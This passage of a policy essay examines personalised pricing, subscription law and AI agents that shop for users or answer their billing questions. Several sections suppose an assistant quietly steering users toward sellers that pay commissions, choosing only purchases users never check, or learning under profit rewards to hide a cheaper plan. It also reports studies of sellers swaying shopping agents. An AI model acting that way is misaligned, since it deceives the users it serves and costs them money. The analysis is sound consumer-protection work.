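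A ban on charging some customers more than the standard price can also fail if it exempts discounts. Suppose a phone company's standard price is £350 a year. Ben pays that, but the company charges Ann £420 because she is unlikely to leave. If the law forbids this, the company can make £420 the standard price and offer Ben £70 off when he seems about to go, so both pay what they paid before.

FPF describes two ways legislators have tried to deal with this. Connecticut lets retailers offer discounts to keep customers, but only if they prominently post the price and terms. New Jersey requires public, uniform conditions that a broad group of people can meet. Ann could find out about the discount under either rule, though she might not qualify for it under Connecticut's.

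The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a different gap. Li argues that it works best when a firm sets prices using data that identify a person. A website could charge more to any visitor who behaves like customers who rarely compare prices, without knowing who the visitor is. The data on that behaviour may count as anonymous, in which case the regulation doesn't apply.

### Disclosure to people who aren't looking

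The FTC reasons that people who don't know a price is personalised can't take steps to avoid it, such as browsing privately or choosing another shop. That is a good argument for telling them, but a notice helps only if they read it and act on it.

Suppose 1,000 customers each overpay by £70 a year, a fifth of them read a notice about personalised pricing, and half of those readers switch. The notice saves 100 people a total of £7,000 a year, and the other 900 still overpay by a total of £63,000. The remaining customers are less likely to switch on average, so the firm's pricing software may then raise their price.

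The content of the notice matters too. A label stating that personal data affected the price doesn't show Ann what anyone else pays. The FTC asks for more detail, such as a notice that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on her earlier purchases from the same account. Even that notice leaves out the price difference. If Ann's renewal letter stated that a new customer would pay £70 less, she would know how much she could save by phoning. The Hungarian publicity campaign showed that a well-timed message can work.

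Disclosure might even weaken an inert user's legal position. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A customer can't reasonably avoid a hidden price difference, but once the firm discloses it, the firm can argue that she could have read the notice and shopped elsewhere. The FTC takes no position on whether some personalised pricing remains unfair after full disclosure, and the answer would decide most cases involving inattentive users.

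A notice can still help Ann if somebody else reads it. Journalists and regulators can use disclosures to find out which firms charge loyal customers more, and software working for her could read every notice she receives.

### The case against bans

Opponents of bans point to people who gain from personalised prices. White, in *US Senate Judiciary unpacks potential paths to address surveillance pricing*, reports the argument that such prices improve efficiency and let price-sensitive people buy products they otherwise would not. In *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, the law firm Steptoe gives the example of a coupon for something a customer hasn't bought for several months, and argues that if the coupon leads to an extra purchase, it increases the total gain to buyer and seller.

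Suppose a shopper would pay up to £6 for a bag of coffee that costs the shop £4 and normally sells for £8. With a coupon for £2.50 off, she buys it for £5.50. She gains 50p and the shop gains £1.50, so a ban that stopped the coupon would leave both worse off.

Raising Ann's renewal price from £350 to £420 creates no extra sale. It moves £70 from her to the insurer, and some other customers who get the same increase will go to the trouble of leaving. The coffee example therefore supports allowing targeted discounts that bring in new buyers, but gives little support to higher prices for people who would have stayed anyway. Most of the new laws allow at least some of these discounts.

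The objection that bans make firms compete less for newcomers is more relevant to Ann. Prices for new customers rose after Britain introduced its renewal-price rule, although the rule's effect on average prices is uncertain. The FTC finds only limited research on personalised pricing in general. It concludes that the practice probably raises profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

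A partial ban on personalised pricing may hurt consumers. Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found in a 2024 paper, which the FTC cites, that consumers can be worse off when only some firms in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. Maryland's law covers only food shops of at least 15,000 square feet, so smaller competitors may still personalise their prices. The finding is a reason to check whether this harms shoppers.

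Li would prefer to give people more control over their data, and rejects both a ban and leaving firms alone. More control could suit someone who wants to trade her purchase history for discounts. It would do less for inert users, who would have to find the settings and change them.

### Making it easier to leave

Cancellation rules help people who have already decided to leave. The main American law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, forbids firms from charging people for an online subscription without their express informed consent and requires a simple way to stop the charges.

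The FTC used this law in its largest subscription case. In June 2023 it sued Amazon, accusing it of signing people up for Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and then making it hard to leave. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks over four pages, which offered 15 options. Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's epic about a long war.

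Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC expected to cover about 35 million people. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

Some of the refunds were automatic, so they reached inert users too. Amazon had to pay up to $51 to people who had joined through the disputed pages and had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. At $14.99 a month, that covers less than four months of fees, so a member who had paid for years without using Prime recovered only a small part of the cost. Amazon was able to find people to repay from its usage records, which a firm could also use to find people to exploit.

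The FTC has found it harder to establish a general rule. In October 2024 it adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which required firms to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining it. In July 2025, shortly before the rule's main parts were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The objection was procedural, so the FTC remained free to try again.

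Even if the rule had survived, it would have done little for people who had forgotten their subscriptions. The FTC had dropped two proposals from its earlier draft. One would have required annual reminders for some subscriptions. The other would have stopped firms from making new offers to a cancelling customer unless she first agreed to hear them, which would have limited what a retention chatbot could do.

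The subscription rules in Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 require firms to remind customers before a free trial ends and at intervals after that, give them further chances to change their minds, and let them leave easily. The government first planned to bring these rules into force in spring 2026, but postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

The European Commission scheduled its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. Its plans cover subscriptions that are hard to cancel, manipulative website designs and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and national governments have to approve any such law, so it can't help users for some time.

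Reminders matter more than easy cancellation for inattentive users. The subscriber in the earlier example, who has a 10% chance of reconsidering each month, makes nine unwanted payments on average, even if cancelling takes a single click. If a reminder every six months raised that chance to 50% in the month it arrived, and she stopped wanting the service just after a reminder, she would make about 5.6 unwanted payments on average. If she reconsidered every time she was reminded, the average would be about 3.7.

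### Software that works for the user

A user's agent is software that searches, compares, buys or cancels on the user's behalf. It could in principle counter both kinds of inertia, because it can fill in forms and keep track of renewal dates.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents can very cheaply do much of the work of using markets, such as finding out prices, negotiating and checking that others keep their promises. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because of the costs of this work. Agents can also negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months, because they are limited by computing power rather than time. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce profits most where firms rely on customers' mistakes, for example by selling phone contracts that don't match how people use their phones.

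Insurance renewals look well suited to users' own agents. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents do best when a person's preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things that are hard to explain. Finding the same insurance cover for less money is closer to the seller's problem.

Agents can also help people who don't have them, depending on how firms set prices. In the earlier example of an insurer with equal numbers of attentive and inert users, suppose half of the inert users get agents and then respond to prices as attentive users do.

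| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single price for everyone | £126.67 | £122.86 |
| Separate price, inert users who get an agent | £140 | £120 |
| Separate price, inert users without one | £140 | £140 |

Everyone pays £3.81 less if the insurer charges a single price, but if it sets separate prices, only the people who got agents gain, and the insurer has a reason to identify them. The spread of users' agents and a rule against personalised prices would therefore reinforce each other.

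The people who most need an agent of their own may be the last to get one, because a user who doesn't open her renewal letters is unlikely to set up software to read them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that providers might bundle agents with phones. That could reach such users by default, but the phone's maker would then choose whose agent they got.

The agent must also determine when to act without the user's approval. If it finds Ann a policy for £350 and asks her to approve the switch, she may ignore the message as she ignored the insurer's letter. If it switches without asking, she saves £70, but it may have misjudged what cover she needed.

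Firms will respond as well. Shahidi and colleagues describe websites that already block outside agents through technical rules, terms of service and lawsuits. Websites have some legitimate reasons to do so, because agents use data that cost money to produce and create traffic that the sites pay for. But an insurer that blocks agents also makes its prices harder to compare. Firms may also make their prices more complicated to hinder comparison. Many economists once expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

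### What sways a shopping agent

Asking many sellers at once widens the choice. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods to simulate shoppers. For each shopper, they picked a product that the real reviewer had later bought and rated highly. That product was among the options compared in about a fifth of cases when the shopper had to choose a platform first, and in nearly nine-tenths when an agent asked every platform.

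But an agent that sees more products can still choose badly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked AI models to choose something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The effects they estimated imply the following rates for the AI models.

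| Model | Most favoured position | Chosen | Least favoured position | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | Bottom row, third | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | Bottom row, first | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | Bottom row, second | 6% |

Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly change its effect on their choices. Strong position effects also remained when the models received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. A website that knew which agent a customer used could therefore put its most profitable product in the position that agent tended to choose. The advantage might not last, because an update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

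The models also made mistakes about price. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. With a 1% discount, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, made this mistake in more than 63% of trials. Errors fell sharply when the discount was 10%. Ann's insurer charges her 20% more than it charges Ben, so even these models would probably have chosen the lower price if they had seen both.

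Sellers can write for agents too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents, without changing the products. One round of rewriting significantly raised a product's sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of market share, depending on the agent.

Newer models made fewer errors in the price and instruction-following tests, and much stronger models have since replaced all three in the table, so the exact figures are out of date. The position effects also came from a vague request. An agent with a narrower task, such as finding the cheapest policy with the same cover, would be swayed less by position.

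Exaggerated claims are a harder problem because an agent may be unable to check them before it buys. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, each platform offered one product and a short explanation of why it suited the shopper. A third of the platforms wrote confident, one-sided explanations that played down the product's limits without inventing facts. These platforms won 73–78% of the top places in the agent's ranking.

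In a second version, the agent kept records of how each platform's claims compared with what the shopper reported after buying, and consulted them the next time. The exaggerating platforms' share of top places fell to 36–41%, close to their one-third share of the market, and shoppers more often bought the product that the real reviewer had liked.

These shoppers were language models, and they gave feedback after each purchase. An insurance customer buys once a year and may never make a claim, so her agent would be slow to learn whether an insurer's promises were true.

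### Inertia towards the assistant

The same records can make it harder for a user to leave her agent. In the simulations, each agent kept its history for one user and did not share it with other agents. A user who switched to another provider's agent would lose the records that protected her from exaggerated claims, and might also lose what the first agent had learned about her tastes, household and earlier purchases.

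This is a switching cost, and the agent's provider could profit from it as any other firm could. Suppose an assistant finds two equivalent insurance policies for Ann. One costs £350 and the other costs £380, but the insurer selling the second pays the assistant's provider a £25 commission. If training a new assistant would take £40 worth of Ann's time, she won't leave over a single £30 loss, even if she notices it. The provider can therefore recommend the more expensive policy, collect the commission and keep her as a customer.

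If she doesn't notice, she can lose more than the £40. Delegation makes noticing less likely, because she uses the assistant to avoid comparing policies herself. Suppose it steers one purchase in 20 towards a seller that pays, and she checks one randomly chosen purchase a year. Her chance of catching it in any year is 5%. The other checks will show that it chose well, so she may trust it more and check less often. It could also learn to steer her only on purchases she never checks.

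Whether a provider has reason to do this depends on who pays it. Software is cheap to copy, and Shahidi and colleagues expect that providers may offer some agents free and support them with advertising. Others may charge a subscription. A provider that offers a free assistant profits later, as an insurer does after a cheap first year. A provider that charges a subscription doesn't need to earn from sellers, but it could still accept their money.

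Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. An agent provided by a shopping website may work better there because it can use the site's data and tools. But it may also favour the site's own products or never consider other sites, and it is harder to take elsewhere. An agent that the user brings can compare sites, though platforms may slow it down or block it.

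Bringing her own agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because few people will build one themselves. If a company supplies it, she is that company's user, and the software that chooses her recommendations is a firm's agent too. It could learn from past users which users will stay after poor recommendations, just as the insurer's software learned about Ann.

She would still be better off in one respect, because she would have to watch only one assistant instead of the suppliers of all ten contracts. If the assistant cost her £30 on each contract, leaving it would save her £300 a year, far more than the £40 it would take to train another. The provider therefore has an incentive to steer her rarely or by small amounts, so that she has less reason to check.

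To reduce lock-in, Shahidi and colleagues recommend rules that make agents work with different platforms and protect users' ability to move them between settings. Letting users transfer their stored memory to a competing assistant would lower the £40 cost in the example, but it wouldn't show Ann that she had a reason to move. A second assistant from an unconnected provider could repeat some of the first one's searches and report any large price difference. The searches would cost very little, but Ann would have to set up the second assistant and read its reports.

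## Whom the agent should serve

Ann also has a phone contract. Her monthly bill has just gone up from £22 to £24, and she asks the chatbot on the phone company's website why. The chatbot can see that the company raised its prices last month, that she uses very little data, and that the company's £20 plan would suit her just as well. Serving her costs the company £12 a month on either plan, so it earns £12 a month from her now and would earn £8 if she switched. She hasn't asked about other plans. Should the chatbot mention the cheaper one?

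A friend who worked at the company would probably mention it, but an employee with a revenue target might not. The answer for a chatbot depends on whom it works for, which is harder to say for software than for a person.

### One chatbot, several companies

The chatbot talks to Ann, but the phone company pays for it, and it may run on a language model that another company trained. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts this arrangement with human agency. A human agent may also work through organisations and sub-agents, but the law treats each link in the chain as one principal and one agent. With an AI agent, the user and the companies that train the model, host it and supply its tools can all influence how it behaves.

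*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Ann is not the chatbot's principal by that test, because she didn't appoint it and can't control it. The chatbot isn't a legal agent either, because it can't consent to anything and a court can't fine it. Any legal duty has to fall on a company, so the practical question is what the phone company and its suppliers owe Ann when the chatbot talks to her.

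AI companies use the word "principal" more loosely. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. If the phone company's chatbot ran on Claude, Ann would be one of its principals in Anthropic's sense but not in the legal sense.

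### What loyalty means for human agents

The duty of loyalty legally requires some agents to put the principal's interests before their own and those of third parties. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for 100 widgets and asks an agent to get them. The agent pays a seller only $9,000 but still charges the buyer the full amount and pockets the other $1,000. The buyer gets the widgets at the agreed price and may never learn of the lower one, but the agent has still broken the duty.

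Principals need a duty of loyalty because they can't list in advance everything an agent must not do. The duty also suits people who don't pay attention, since the agent owes it whether or not anyone is checking.

An agent who is loyal to one side of a deal can't be equally loyal to the other. An estate agent who works for the seller should try to get the highest price. She must not lie to the buyer about the roof, but she doesn't have to reveal that the seller would take £10,000 less. Many American states let one agent represent both sides if both give informed consent, although *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece from The Capitol Forum, argues that an estate agent cannot do this because the two sides' aims are irreconcilable. A dual agent can't push for the best price for either side, so each gets a weaker form of loyalty than its own agent would owe.

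A financial adviser paid by commission has a different conflict. The client appoints her, but a fund company pays her more if she recommends its fund. Disclosure is the mildest remedy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) draws a comparison with medicine, where a doctor who suggests a drug trial should tell the patient about any financial stake in its success. Britain went further, and since the end of 2012 it has banned fund companies from paying advisers commission on new investment recommendations.

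Ann's chatbot most resembles the seller's estate agent. The phone company chose it and pays for it, and nobody has promised Ann that it will take her side. But a user may not see it that way when the chatbot answers questions about her own account in a friendly tone.

### An agent that openly works for the firm

One answer is to accept that the chatbot works for the phone company, tell users so, and require it only to be honest and obey the law. There is a good case for this, since people deal with salespeople every day and make allowances for them. If the company promised loyalty while still rewarding the software for revenue, Ann would lower her guard and might end up worse off than with a chatbot that was openly selling to her. As in the earlier example of the optional extras, a user who knew how the agent picked its recommendations could correct for its bias. And when a price is open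 to negotiation, the firm is entitled to have somebody argue its side.

In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard would let an agent serve a company as long as its users know that it does. Otherwise, she wants lawmakers to make the agent work for the user.

An honest agent of the phone company would tell Ann that her bill rose because of the annual price increase. If she asked whether there was a cheaper plan, it would have to tell her about the £20 one. If she didn't ask, honesty alone would not require it to mention that plan.

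British law may require more. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in March 2026, makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the software. The guidance tells businesses to make sure their agents don't mislead customers through what they "do and do not say". An agent that answers customers' queries must also give them all the information they need to make informed decisions. The CMA can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

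Whether that covers Ann depends on what counts as a decision. On a broad reading, she decides every month to stay on the £24 plan, and she needs to know about the £20 one to make an informed choice. On a narrow reading, she asked about a charge and wasn't deciding anything. The CMA's examples include refunds, marketing and queries about prices and rights, but not a customer who asks about one thing and would benefit from hearing about another. If the narrow reading is right, the rule protects inattentive users least, because they aren't making a decision.

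The duty to be open has a similar gap. The CMA wants businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. A company that runs a comparison service must also disclose how it ranks deals and any links it has with suppliers. Ann would learn from an "AI assistant" label that she isn't talking to a person, but not that the company rewards the software for keeping her on an expensive plan.

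### Why a general assistant is a poor salesman

A firm that wants its agent to sell may have to train it to do so. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) studied how general assistants respond to people who want to buy something and found that they sell badly. He has an interest in that finding because he works for Aiso, a company with commercial ties to a sales agent called Javo.

Tannenbaum took 12,178 older conversations with OpenAI's models on commercial subjects and picked out 279 that began with something like a request for buying advice. He then searched the assistant's first replies for certain phrases and found the language of recommendation in 63 and qualifications such as "it depends" in 109. None contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter search found 56 people who plainly wanted to buy, and none of the first replies to them contained such a phrase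 either.

Counting phrases can't show whether anybody bought anything. Many of these people were probably not on a seller's website, so the assistant had no cart to add to. More recent answers suggest that the assistants respond to what a person asks for. Tannenbaum looked at 383 questions his company used in 2026 to monitor how AI models describe brands. GPT-5.4 used transaction phrases in about 10% of its answers to questions containing words such as "buy" or "book", and in none of its answers to questions that only asked for a recommendation.

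He also tested what happens when a firm tells a model to sell. GPT-5-nano, a small model, answered five invented customers twice, once as a general assistant and once as a "responsible" sales representative.

| | General assistant | Sales representative |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a concrete next step | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Clearly chose the right product | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Offered to do something it had no tools to do | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

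One of the customers needed an office and said the business might outgrow it after six months. The customer could choose a six-month term or a 24-month contract with a lower monthly price. The general assistant wavered between the two. The sales representative recommended the 24-month contract and offered to lock it in, which would have committed an unsure buyer for two years.

Five cases, each run once and scored by the researcher, are only an illustration. They do show that telling a model to sell responsibly doesn't guarantee it will notice when a product is wrong for the customer.

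Tannenbaum makes the most careful case for an openly commercial agent. Tannenbaum concludes that a general assistant's reluctance to sell is probably good for its users, and that firms should not try to change it. A firm that wants to sell should instead use a separate agent that discloses its commercial role, has verified facts about the firm's products and is allowed to tell a customer that none of them fits.

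The first difficulty with openness is that it costs the firm money. Tannenbaum cites a 2026 study by Farmer and Harding, which found that an explicit profit motive can make people willing to pay less for something an AI recommends than for something a human recommends. A firm therefore has a reason to keep the agent's role vague.

The second is that the usual checks on a sales agent miss harm to inert customers. Tannenbaum describes a separate field study that the company behind Javo ran on 100 websites. Among visitors who engaged with the agent, Javo turned 21.6% more into buyers than a leading general model did with the same tools. The company also monitored unsupported claims, returns, complaints and cancellations. But a customer who never looks at her plan won't return it, complain about it or cancel it, however badly it suits her.

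Separating sales from advice doesn't settle Ann's case either. She went to what she took for a help desk, where the company profits from what the agent leaves out rather than from anything it sells.

### An agent that owes the user loyalty

Several recent proposals would give Ann the protection that a lawyer owes a client. The idea is older than today's agents. *AI loyalty* defines a loyal AI system as one designed to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put users' interests first. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls for a legal duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents for consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health.

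Riedl and Desai show why ordinary safety training doesn't already make an agent loyal to its user. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The agent has done the task, told no lies and offended nobody, so it could pass as helpful, honest and harmless. A human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty.

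The best argument for a duty of loyalty in Ann's case is that it doesn't depend on her doing anything. She can't inspect the chatbot's training or see what it tells Ben. A disclosure helps her only if she reads it, and competition helps only if she shops around. The company would owe her loyalty even in the years when she never thinks about her phone plan.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) adds that a company can breach such a duty without harming anyone. If it trains an assistant to maximise retention, its interests may already conflict with those of its users, and it should remove or neutralise the conflict or stop providing the service. Under this view, Ann wouldn't have to prove what she lost, which is difficult when the harm comes from something the chatbot didn't mention.

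A chatbot loyal to Ann would tell her about the £20 plan, but if a rival sold an equally good plan for £15, the chatbot would have to mention that too. The phone company would then be paying for software that sends its customers away. Few companies would offer such a chatbot, and some would go back to a page of frequently asked questions, which wouldn't tell her about the £20 plan either.

Erickson's version is less demanding. A company could disclose a conflict, eliminate it or have its agent decline to advise. The chatbot might tell Ann that it has information only about the company's own plans, that one of them would save her £4 a month, and that she may find better deals elsewhere. This resembles dual agency. It would save her £48 a year, compared with £108 under full loyalty, and a company could plausibly accept it.

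It is also unclear whether the phone company would owe Ann loyalty. In Lange's account, the duty arises when a company undertakes to act in a user's interest, either openly or through its product's design, and the user reasonably relies on that. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant is meant for advice or emotional support, when it invites people to share a lot about themselves, and when they use it for a long time. A general assistant that someone has used for months would normally qualify, but an ordinary one-off purchase would not.

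A two-minute chat about a bill is much closer to the purchase. A bigger problem is that a duty that grows with reliance would give the strongest protection to people who consult an assistant every day and the weakest to those who never look at their bills. Ann has been a customer for years, but she hasn't relied on the company's judgement about her plan, because she hasn't thought about her plan at all.

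Erickson answers three other objections. The first is that a chatbot is a tool and can't owe duties, to which Erickson replies that the companies that design and deploy it can. The second is that loyalty would be too burdensome, and Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices manage it. This comparison is only partly convincing, because clients usually pay their lawyers, while the phone company pays for the chatbot. The third is that a loyal agent might override what people want. Erickson thinks it should advise and warn rather than act as a moral authority. For Ann, that means the agent should mention the £20 plan but not move her to it without asking.

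Enforcement may be the hardest part. According to Kolt (2026), the incentives, monitoring and legal penalties that usually keep human agents loyal might not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. A regulator could read a thousand of the phone company's chats and find every one polite and accurate. It would detect the disloyalty only by comparing which customers were told about the cheaper plan.

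### An agent that serves the firm within fixed limits

A middle position is an agent that works for the firm within limits the firm can't remove. The phone company could have it sell phones, keep to certain subjects and not mention rivals, but could not make it deceive or exploit Ann. These limits restrict the company less than loyalty would. Ann also has to do less than she would under openness, because the limits protect her even if she has read nothing and relied on nobody.

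Such limits can come from the company that trained the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business may narrow what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should refuse to help break consumer protection law. Claude should also volunteer relevant information by default, though a business's legitimate reasons can outweigh this.

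Under these rules, how the chatbot should answer the billing question depends on the company's instructions. If the company has given none about other plans, the chatbot should probably mention the £20 one. If the company has told it to discuss only bills, it can probably leave that plan out. If Ann then asks about cheaper plans, it should tell her that it can't help with that, and it must not claim that there are none. The constitution leaves a difficult question to the model's judgement, which is whether wanting to keep £4 a month from a customer who hasn't noticed is a legitimate business reason.

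OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it updated in October 2026. Tannenbaum says it emphasises honesty, respect for instructions and users' freedom to decide for themselves. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. That promise addresses a conflict between OpenAI and the users of its own assistant, but it doesn't cover a phone company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and wants to protect its revenue.

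Developers' rules have other weaknesses. The developer writes them voluntarily, can change them and earns its money from the businesses they restrain. A business that dislikes the rules can choose another model, or avoid them without giving any improper instruction. For example, if the phone company never gives the chatbot a list of its plans, the chatbot can't mention a cheaper one. The rules also don't apply to the pricing software behind Ann's insurance quote, which isn't a language model.

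The law is harder to avoid. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which accompanied the March guidance, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" if its makers optimise it for engagement, sales or other commercial goals. A business is likely to be breaking the law if its agent steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests. The business is responsible for the result, so it can't excuse itself by blaming the model's developer or a missing list of plans.

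### What the limit should be

Requiring the phone company to treat its customers alike, so that the chatbot can't mention the cheaper plan to Ben and hide it from Ann, might not be enough, because of the profit rule from the section on recommendations. Suppose half of the customers on the £24 plan are like Ann, with a 95% chance of staying if they hear nothing and 97% if they hear about the £20 plan. The other half are like Ben, with a 50% chance of staying if they hear nothing and 90% if they hear about the £20 plan. Everyone who hears about the cheaper plan and stays moves to it.

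| Who hears about the £20 plan | Monthly profit from a user like Ann | Monthly profit from a user like Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users like Ben | £11.40 | £7.20 | £9.30 |
| Nobody | £11.40 | £6.00 | £8.70 |
| Everybody | £7.76 | £7.20 | £7.48 |

A company that is free to choose tells only the people who might leave, but if it has to treat everyone alike, it does best to tell nobody. Ben then loses his chance to save money, and Ann gains nothing. Ann is better off only if the company has a duty to tell everyone who would clearly save money.

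Such a duty would cost the company £1.82 a month more per customer than telling only users like Ben. The company would try to recover the money, and could do so by raising the price of the £20 plan or withdrawing it. Withdrawing the plan would bring the average profit from these customers back to £8.70, but the company would lose the newcomers it attracts. As with the renewal-price rule in insurance, the benefit to Ann depends on whether the company still has to use the same product to compete for new customers.

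British phone companies already have a duty of this kind. Since February 2020, the communications regulator, Ofcom, has required them to tell customers about their best deals at least once a year after their minimum contract ends. A chatbot could do the same at a better moment. Ann may be busy when the yearly message arrives and never read it, but when she asks the chatbot about her bill, she is already thinking about what she pays.

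A duty to mention a clearly cheaper plan from the same company therefore seems the most defensible rule for the billing case. The company wouldn't have to advertise its rivals or act as Ann's adviser, and Ann would hear about the plan without having to ask. The main drawback is that somebody has to define "clearly cheaper". A £20 plan with less data is a bargain for Ann but a nuisance for someone whose use varies, and the South American phone customers described earlier showed that well-meant advice about plans can be wrong or unwelcome.

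Loyalty better suits software that a user has chosen to act for her. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and Britain's data protection regulator published a joint statement on such personal agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to the agents. In November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of the firms that sell these agents.

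Companies can make the two kinds of software hard to tell apart. The phone company might rename its chatbot "your personal assistant", put it in an app, invite Ann to share her budget and her calendar, and encourage her to ask it what to buy. The company would still pay for the chatbot and earn £4 a month more if the chatbot didn't mention the £20 plan. But the company would have given Ann good reason to think that the assistant was acting in her interest. Under Lange's test, that could be enough to create a duty of loyalty, even if the company denied it in the terms and conditions.

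## Writing the choice into the agent's objective and testing it

Suppose the phone company instructs its chatbot to tell customers about a clearly cheaper plan, then trains it on monthly profit. With users like Ann, a reply that mentions the £20 plan earns the company an average of £7.76 a month, and a reply that leaves it out earns £11.40. Training makes the higher-earning replies more likely. The instruction is the same in every conversation and adds nothing to either score, so the chatbot can gradually learn to ignore it.

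The software behind Ann's insurance quote doesn't read instructions, so a policy of putting customers first has no effect unless someone changes its formula or limits the prices it can choose.

Rewards can also make an agent more loyal than instructions do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to stop language models from revealing private facts about the people they represented. Prompting Marin-8B, a small model, to think about loyalty left its leakage score at about 57%, but rewarding it for protecting the facts cut the score to 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the prompt lowered the score from 37% to 19%, and training lowered it to 6%.

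### What each rule does to prices

The table uses the earlier example of an insurer that spends £100 a year on each customer and has equal numbers of attentive and inert users. It compares unrestricted profit-seeking with four ways of limiting it.

| Rule for the software | Attentive users pay | Inert users pay | Attentive users who renew | Inert users who renew | Average profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
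| Maximise profit from each group | £120 | £140 | 50% | 50% | £15.00 |
| Charge everyone the same | £126.67 | £126.67 | 33% | 67% | £13.33 |
| Renew only if the user confirms | £120 | £120 | 50% | 50% | £10.00 |
| Maximise profit plus half of users' gains | £113.33 | £126.67 | 67% | 67% | £13.33 |
| Renew by default, but count only confirmed renewals | £120 | £120 | 50% | 75% | £12.50 |

As before, a common price helps inert users at the expense of attentive ones and the insurer. Inertia still affects the price, because the software bases it on how customers respond on average. If everyone were attentive, the common price would be £120.

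Requiring confirmation saves inert users £20 compared with unrestricted pricing, leaves attentive users' price unchanged, and cuts the insurer's profit by a third. This assumes that having to confirm makes inert users respond exactly as attentive ones do.

### Giving users' welfare a weight

The fourth rule adds users' gains to the objective. A user's gain is the most she would pay to stay if she thought about it, minus the price she pays. The software then maximises

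profit + w × users' gains

where w is the weight on users. Raising the price by £1 brings in £1 from everyone who stays and costs each of them £1, so the increase is now worth only 1 − w times as much. The users it drives away lose almost nothing, because they were close to leaving anyway. The pricing rule becomes

m = (1 − w) × r/(−r′)

With a weight of one-half, the insurer earns the same as it would with a common price, and inert users pay the same, but attentive users pay £13.33 less. On these figures the weight is the better rule, unless equal treatment matters for its own sake. Inert users still pay twice the margin that attentive users pay, as they would at any weight below one.

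A weight works less well when the agent faces a yes-or-no choice. If the chatbot mentions the £20 plan to users like Ann, the company loses £3.64 a month on average and the users gain £3.88. The chatbot would mention the plan only if the weight on users exceeded 0.94. With a weight of one-half, the company could truthfully claim that its chatbot valued customers' welfare, but the chatbot still wouldn't tell Ann about the plan. A fixed duty to mention the plan avoids this problem.

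The weight also requires a measure of users' gains. Renewals are the easiest measure to collect, but they are misleading. Suppose the insurer treats each renewal as a sign of satisfaction worth £10. The software then charges attentive users £115 and inert users £135. Both groups pay £5 less than before, but inert users still pay £20 more than attentive ones.

### Forbidding the use of predicted retention

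A rule against setting prices by predicted retention has to cover results as well as methods. Otherwise the insurer could delete its retention model and let a Q-learning agent find similar prices directly from past profits. Requiring the same margin over expected cost for every customer prevents this and produces the common price in the table.

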